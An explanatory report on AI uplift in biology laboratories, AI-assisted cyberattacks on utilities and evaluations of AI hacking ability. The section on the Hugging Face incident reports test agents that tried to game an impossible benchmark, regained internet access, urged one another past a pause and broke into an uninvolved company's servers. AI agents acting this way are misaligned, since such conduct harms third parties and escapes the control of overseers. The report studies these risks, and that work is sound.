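For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, each tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024. Three of the five with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

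If AI had no effect, groups this small would still show a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers described the study as a pilot and are more interested in how people used the model. In an early version of the study, a model that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later model did not do this, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

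The largest trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

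The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless materials standing in for dangerous ones. They received safety training and a description of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it and no help from other people. Those with AI could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. All 153 participants had four hours of training in how to use AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be success in all three core tasks.

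| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result was therefore null, with slightly fewer people succeeding with AI than without it. But people with AI were ahead in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they learned to grow cells about six days sooner. From all five tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis only after the trial had produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

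Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 messages a day. Those who used it more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

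Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. Both numbers were too high, and the predicted gap did not appear. Active Site concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the models of mid-2025 did not have a large effect.

Five people completed all three tasks with only the internet for help, and more than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. In the dispute over tacit knowledge, these results are weak evidence against the view that beginners cannot learn such work by themselves. But the participants all had a fully equipped laboratory, and the trial did not require them to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

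### Why the beginners gained so little

Two obvious explanations for the null result were that beginners could not physically carry out good advice and that the advice was bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models had often given wrong advice.

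A reanalysis focused on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to make a choice on the computer before starting the laboratory work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, or about one in five, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many people had asked for several options at once, and the notebooks showed that they then used a wrong one. By their last attempt, only 29 had made a choice that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the laboratory work itself may have been as high as 41%.

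If all 60 people had made a workable choice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Even so, better choices could have led to up to twice as many successes without any improvement in manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. The null result may not hold for newer models, because wrong advice contributed to the failures and developers correct such errors with each new model. A better chatbot would have made little difference if most of the failures had come from poor lab technique.

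The analysis looked at one step, which the researchers picked because they expected a model to be useful there. The other steps may have depended more on practice, and a better answer to one question does not guarantee that a person will finish three long tasks. Only a new trial with current models could settle how much the improvement helps people in the lab.

### Why a null result does not prove safety

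The Active Site trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

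The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 beginner in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project alone, and that AI raises this to 5 in 1,000. There would be five times as many capable people, but if a trial gave AI to 77 beginners, there would be a 68% chance that none of them succeeded. It is also hard to infer from the average effect on ordinary volunteers how much AI would help the few people who are unusually able or determined.

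The volunteers also differed from attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They could not study outside their sessions, ask others for help or continue after eight weeks, but they had a safe, well-stocked laboratory and no reason to hide. METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's authors, accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen outside them. Many participants may not have learned to use the models well. For instance, four in ten of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, though it is unclear whether sending pictures would have helped.

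All these studies go out of date quickly. Companies launched four new frontier models while METR and Active Site ran the trial. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have since replaced every model the participants used. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, far too little time for a laboratory trial.

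METR suggests running trials about twice a year alongside the quicker benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, within the range that METR gives for two leading biology benchmarks, so finding people who can organise a trial is harder than funding it. This schedule would suit a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, but not an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release.

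The largest gap in the evidence concerns experts. METR thinks work on designing trials for them should start now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials with beginners have tested the group that benefits least. The Active Site data give this idea little support, since prior experience did not noticeably change how much AI helped. However, everyone in that trial had so little experience that the comparison was weak.

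### Why a high score does not prove danger

A benchmark score shows that a model can answer a certain kind of question, but not that a beginner would ask the question, recognise a wrong answer or be able to act on a right one. In the Active Site trial, people using AI models finished no more of the core tasks than the control group, even though the models included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists a few months earlier.

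The test questions also have a different purpose from an attacker's. Researchers leave out hazardous material for good reason and assume that skill with harmless material indicates skill with the dangerous kind. Reflection cautions that its question tests do not measure laboratory success or improvement in a user's work. It is also uncertain how trial results relate to real harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Their forecast is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that uplift in one set of tasks does not translate directly into risk.

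David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes this as a blind spot in current practice. Krueger is right that tests cannot show safety, since no trial can cover every user and every method. But he overstates how well benchmarks can show danger. A high score on a set of questions is mainly a reason to run a laboratory trial, where a large and repeated gain would be serious evidence of danger.

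When models did much worse than specialists on basic questions, developers could stop testing, because such models were unlikely to give a beginner expert help. The high scores that models get now are less useful. Zhang notes that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that a clear "rule-out" of its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

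The Active Site trial did at least establish how often beginners succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely. Only 6.6% completed the core tasks. METR gives the example of a future trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points, which would more than triple that rate.

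## How could AI disrupt critical infrastructure?

In the biology experiments, AI models did far better on written questions than at helping beginners in a laboratory. A cyberattack, however, takes place almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent can do much of the work itself instead of advising a person. The physical obstacle comes later, because taking control of a power company's computers does not necessarily give an attacker control of its power supply.

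US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government counts 16 sectors, including energy, water, food, banking and health care. Many of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve only a few thousand people and have no security staff.

### Office networks and operational technology

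A utility typically has two kinds of computer system. Its office network handles email, payroll and bills. Its operational technology, or OT, runs physical equipment, for example by reading the pressure in a pipe and opening a valve. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, describes OT in the podcast *OT Under Threat* as "all the stuff you have in IT, plus physics". Programmable logic controllers, small, sturdy computers that each run a particular set of machines, do much of this monitoring and control.

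An intruder in the office network can steal data or lock staff out of their files, but the pumps usually keep running. Many utilities separate the office network from the one that controls industrial equipment. That equipment differs from one site to the next, so an intruder who wants to cause a particular effect has to learn what each machine does at that site. Engineers also design plants to survive faults. Safety systems shut equipment down when pressure or temperature passes a limit, and staff can often work valves and switches by hand.

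The separation is rarely complete, because managers want live production figures in the office and contractors want to service equipment remotely. The safety systems meant to prevent accidents are also computers, so attackers can target them. In August 2017, malware designed to manipulate safety controllers reached those controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, but did not cause an accident. The plant shut down automatically after several controllers entered a safe state, according to the US Treasury, which sanctioned a Russian research institute over the malware in 2020.

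### Two attacks without AI

| | Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attackers reached | Office networks, then the OT of three regional power companies | The office network |
| Who was affected | About 225,000 customers | Users of a pipeline that carries about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel |
| Time to recovery | Up to six hours | Five days until the restart, and a few more until normal service |

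Lee, Assante and Conway (2016), in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, found that the attackers had been inside the electricity companies' networks for at least six months before they cut the power. In their view, the attackers' greatest strength was their patience in studying each company's systems, rather than their tools or expertise. Staff restored the supply by going to substations and operating the switches by hand.

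The repairs took much longer than the blackout. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Ukraine restored power quickly because it had manual backup, which a more modern grid may lack. Zetter noted that many American power systems have none, so a similar attack there might cause a longer outage.

The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline locked files on the company's office network and demanded a ransom, and the company paid about $4.4 million. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company had shut the pipeline down itself to keep the malware from reaching its operational technology (OT), the systems that control the pipeline. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

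The Colonial break-in was less ambitious than the one in Ukraine but caused a longer interruption. The attackers in Ukraine needed months of study to cut power for an evening. Colonial's attackers needed no knowledge of pipelines, because the company shut down its own pipeline as a precaution. AI could therefore cause more shutdowns like Colonial's just by making ordinary break-ins to office computers more common, even without any knowledge of industrial equipment. Such shutdowns are costly but temporary, because the owners can rebuild their computers and resume operations, as they did after NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage.

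### What AI may change

Most specialists say that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper and faster, and few say it has created new kinds of attack. Several gave this view in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, said attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it. A model can now do much of that reading for them.

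AI may also increase the number of capable attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from the rest in how well they direct AI agents through a long operation, rather than in technical skill. If that is right, the pool of attackers could grow quickly, because people can copy the software that directs the agents. Many attacks at once could then leave too few engineers for the repairs. However, the sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it may under-represent the most skilled.

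AI's ability to find software flaws may be less decisive in attacks on critical infrastructure than it sounds. When Dragos joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, it noted that developers had built and tested most AI flaw-finding on ordinary IT systems. The project gives selected organisations early use of a powerful model so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that the first round went mainly to large technology and finance companies, and that suppliers of operational technology complained about being left out. Their complaint was reasonable because attackers often target their equipment.

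Finding a flaw also helps a utility less than it helps an office. An office can install a fix and restart its computers overnight, but a treatment plant may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. Margaret Cunningham, of the security company Darktrace, told Axios that AI does not erase old problems such as exposed equipment, difficult patching and systems that nobody can simply switch off. Many utilities have not fixed flaws that have been public for years, so an attacker may have little need for new ones.

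Defenders can also use AI, but funding and legal constraints limit how quickly they can act. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Mayuresh Dani, of the security company Qualys, told Axios that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources had left communities more vulnerable.

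### What AI may leave unchanged

AI may greatly speed up one part of an attack without shortening the whole attack by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group needs four weeks to take over a utility's office network and 22 more to learn how to disrupt its equipment. An AI agent that completes the first part in a day shortens the attack by only about 15%. If AI also halves the second part, the total falls from 26 weeks to about 11. The dispute among industrial specialists is mostly about this second part.

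Dragos, which sells industrial security products, says in *AI in the Breach* that its investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. It also complains that public discussion has sometimes amplified fear and hype. This scepticism is more credible because Dragos might profit from alarm. Its advice that utilities should monitor their industrial networks more closely is probably sound too, but that advice suits its business.

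WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, thinks AI already makes common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit, though it says AI-enabled attacks have so far been neither autonomous nor highly sophisticated.

Other specialists reply that an attack does not have to be new to succeed. Five US agencies made this case in August 2026 in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). They warned that attackers were using AI-generated programs against a widely used family of industrial controllers, and that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such work required. The attackers relied on public information and known flaws, which is consistent with Dragos's claim that AI has added nothing new. But the advisory casts some doubt on the idea that attackers will stay in the office network because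 industrial equipment is too obscure for them.

In a laboratory test, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller to another. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), the work still needed significant human guidance, which suggests that a beginner could not have done it alone. But the researchers destroyed the controller by accident. A clumsy attacker might therefore do lasting damage without meaning to, and a utility needs longer to replace a broken device than to restore a file.

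AI seems less able to overcome manual control. If staff can disconnect a pump from its computer and run it by hand, the attacker's skill hardly matters. However, the operator must have kept the hand controls, had staff practise using them and employed enough people to cover every site. AI does not directly weaken any of these, but more simultaneous attacks would put more strain on all of them.

### Espionage and theft with AI agents

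Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

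Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. That percentage is weak evidence that Claude could have managed alone, since people chose the targets and built the system that directed it. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not exist and presenting public information as secret. The operation aimed to steal data, so it is better evidence about the office-network stage of an attack than about disrupting a plant.

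By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations in sectors including energy. The break-ins Anthropic describes were at an education company and a retailer, and the group also obtained citizens' records from a government agency. Anthropic does not describe any effect on an energy supply.

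Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group got into an energy company. Anthropic reports that they claimed they could remotely control how much current flowed to electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If this was true, they had some control over physical equipment, though nothing comparable to control of a power station.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The cases therefore involve only weaker models, and only activity that one company could see. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no record with a developer, so public reports probably miss some AI-assisted attacks.

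### AI-assisted attacks on utilities

The best-documented case of AI helping an attacker who reached a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items from it, most of them malicious programs that AI had written.

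An attacker got into a utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. According to Dragos, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude identified a server linking the office network to the utility's operational technology (OT) as a valuable target and looked for a way in. Its attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the OT.

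Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program, and GPT models analysed the stolen data. Dragos estimates that Claude took hours to build tools that would otherwise have taken days or weeks. It used well-documented methods throughout.

Claude's choice of target is more worrying than its speed. A person who broke in to steal records might never have noticed the server or understood what it did. A model that points it out could make a data thief a danger to the water supply almost by chance. Ordinary login protection stopped this attempt and may stop many others, but one failure is weak evidence of what would have happened with a better model or a more careless utility.

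There is much less public evidence about AI's part in the 2026 attacks on American waterworks. In April, EPA (2026) announced a warning that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting OT at drinking water and wastewater systems, and in some cases disrupting it. A larger wave followed in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, counted more than 100 targeted water-sector systems in at least 12 states. Their owners had left them reachable from the internet. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

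Manual control did much to limit the harm. More than 30 of the targeted systems were in Minnesota, where attackers struck over two days. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that some treatment plants shut down temporarily, but most utilities kept running under manual control. Katersky (2026), in *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*, describes two New Jersey utilities that lost their automated systems but continued to supply water by switching to manual operation. Officials near Atlanta briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

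A cyberattack also shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The government told The Irish Times (2026) that the wider energy system was never at risk. The *Telegraph* blamed hackers linked to Iran, but The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* notes that the government had not formally attributed the attack to anyone. Mueller told Axios he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports doubts about whether a single group carried out the American ones.

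Nobody has publicly shown that AI caused any of July's waterworks shutdowns. Its known role at American utilities is in preparing attacks. Axios reports that the AI-generated programs target a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks. But the five agencies behind the August advisory describe the activity they observed as probable reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks, and they do not attribute July's disruptions to AI.

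The July attacks also weaken the case for treating AI as the main problem. Attackers disrupted several waterworks by targeting equipment that owners had left reachable from the internet, and they may not have needed AI. Disconnecting that equipment from the internet would protect it whether or not attackers use AI.

### When no one orders the attack

An AI agent might also damage infrastructure without any user wanting it to. The closest real example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

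An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity; they decide not to stop the test |
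| 4 July | The agents' heavy use of an internal OpenAI service puts it out of action |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and testing under way again, agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

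OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was working for METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some agents organised the others, divided up the work and ran experiments that could spoil their own results but might help the group.

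### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents were apparently trying to pass their test, which required each of them to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

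Agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden strings, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. Both explanations describe attempts to cheat on a test. The effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check and would have accepted the strings they already had.

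The agents did not reliably stop when they knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this exchange as an example of how agents could push one another towards goals that nobody had given them.

The incident caused limited harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a small amount of internal data. They also broke into a customer's application on another company's platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or the availability of its products. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying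 to break things" and had acted with some caution.

The independent findings have several limitations. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the records and could remove confidential details. The records included about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. Their inquiry also left out the earlier incidents in training and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The broad account seems reliable because OpenAI accepts the main facts, but the exact numbers are less certain.

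### From Hugging Face to a power station

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that it might be the last such warning. For infrastructure, the most important fact is that the agents attacked a company that had no part in their test. A utility could become a target in the same way if an agent treated it as a likely source of something useful for an unrelated task.

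OpenAI also did not detect the suspicious activity until six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, and it linked the two a day later. Its staff had seen earlier signs but did not understand their importance. Six days would be long enough for serious harm at a waterworks whose operators had not noticed the problem themselves.

The agents caused one outage, on 4 July, when their heavy use overwhelmed OpenAI's internal service. They had no apparent reason to cause it deliberately, since they depended on the service. This small example suggests that a group of agents could disrupt a system unintentionally.

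The incident does not show that AI agents can stop a physical service. Hugging Face's systems are servers and software of the kind the agents were tested on, and they do not control pumps, turbines or safety equipment. The agents were also looking for information, and an attacker doing that usually benefits if the target keeps running. The agents ran without the protections in OpenAI's products, which the company says would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and the protections would not apply to a stolen or open-weight model. The company expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

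The behaviour was probably not unique to one research model. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a later OpenAI model also attacked targets outside its task, though only in simulations.

An AI agent installed by the utility itself could reach the equipment far more easily than one that has to break in. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the danger of losing control of an AI system depends heavily on where people use it, what tools they give it and what they allow it to do. They count critical infrastructure among the high-stakes settings. If an agent already has permission to operate a plant's controls, the barrier between the office network and the operational technology (OT) offers no protection against it.

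Suppose a water company asks an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill and lets it change the pumping schedule. The agent saves money by running the pumps less at night, but the pressure in part of the network falls too low to keep the water safe. The agent has followed its instructions fairly closely and hacked nothing. An engineer might have caught the mistake if the agent could only recommend schedules, but because it controls the pumps directly, the mistake lasts until someone notices the low pressure and overrides the schedule.

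Stix and colleagues classify such failures by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be. The water company's mistake would be a deviation if staff corrected it within an hour. It could be much more serious if the same agent made the same mistake at hundreds of companies.

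They recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. This would have limited the damage in the example, but it also limits the savings from using the system. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to push organisations to grant broader permissions. The pressure may be greatest at small utilities, which have the most to gain from an agent that can run the plant overnight but the fewest staff to take over manually.

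## What have tests of AI hacking ability found?

An agent that already runs a utility's pumps can cause harm without hacking anything. In most other scenarios the attacker, whether a person or an agent, first has to break in, so it matters how well AI models can hack. Testers know much more about this than about how AI helps people with biology, because they can let a model attack a simulated network as often as they like, without recruiting beginners and waiting eight weeks for a result.

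In April 2026, an AI model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network in every run they completed.

### Three kinds of test

In the simplest tests, called single-flaw benchmarks, a model has to exploit a weakness in one piece of software. A program can score the results, so testers can set hundreds of tasks and compare models easily. But these benchmarks don't test whether a model can work out what is worth attacking or move between computers unnoticed, as a real attacker must. They also reveal that there is a flaw to find.

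In an expert-led assessment, specialists have the model look for flaws in real, up-to-date software and judge what it finds. This is closer to what an attacker faces, because nobody knows beforehand whether a usable flaw exists. But such assessments cover few targets and depend heavily on the experts' skill. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results, because the testers have to keep any new flaw secret until somebody fixes it.

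The third kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack, often over dozens of steps. Ranges test planning and recovery from mistakes, which single-flaw benchmarks mostly miss. They take a long time to build, and AISI had only two in the spring of 2026. They can also omit features of a real target, such as employees who might notice something odd.

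Benchmarks that test a single flaw become too easy for models the fastest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, rates each task by how long a human expert would need for it, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months for the best models, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

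Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so these tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI had limited how much text each model could process per task, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate the length of task a model could complete. The growth rates are rough because experts estimated, rather than measured, the times for more than half of the tasks, but AISI found that leaving out any one model hardly changed the February figure.

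### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Broadly, a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's release, compares the two models.

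| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program operates without seeing its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative result in the table because the benchmark uses flaws that have been public for some time. A model's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, and perhaps ways to exploit them, a problem testers call contamination. A contaminated test partly measures memory, and a model that can only repeat what anyone could look up is of little use to an attacker.

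OpenAI therefore built the second set from flaws that had become public within the previous three months, all in one component of a web browser. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and Sol's fell even further. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder, as the set contains only serious ones.

The newer set also shows a much larger difference between the two models. Astra's score is about 1.3 times Sol's on the original benchmark, partly because scores can't exceed 100%, and about seven times Sol's on the newer one. The newer set has only 20 flaws, and the scores amount to roughly eight for Astra and one for Sol, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck.

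While working on the newer set, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is better evidence of hacking ability than the score, because there were no public reports of these flaws that could have contaminated the model's training data.

The expert-led findings are the most direct evidence for the rating. Specialists tested Astra against a browser and an operating system that were both hardened, or strongly protected against attack. According to OpenAI, the model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. Huge numbers of organisations depend on such software, but OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and two is a small sample. OpenAI had to judge whether the same skill would carry over to other hardened critical systems.

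### An outside tester's results

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also evaluated Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It worked with OpenAI on this, so the evaluation was not wholly independent. The main test consists of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. During the test, Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device.

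Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in Elite, the group rated most difficult.

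Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, but the two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or better tools. Irregular's browser finding, for example, came from a test with one of the browser's main protections switched off, while OpenAI reports that Astra also got past that kind of protection.

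Irregular's results alone would make a Critical rating hard to justify under the part of the threshold that concerns unknown flaws. But a model can also qualify under the second part, which concerns new kinds of attack planned from a goal alone, and single-flaw benchmarks provide almost no evidence about that. Irregular also ran ten longer attack scenarios, on which Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%, but the strongest evidence came from AISI three months after the rating.

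### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first case of an AI completing the whole attack.

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
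| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

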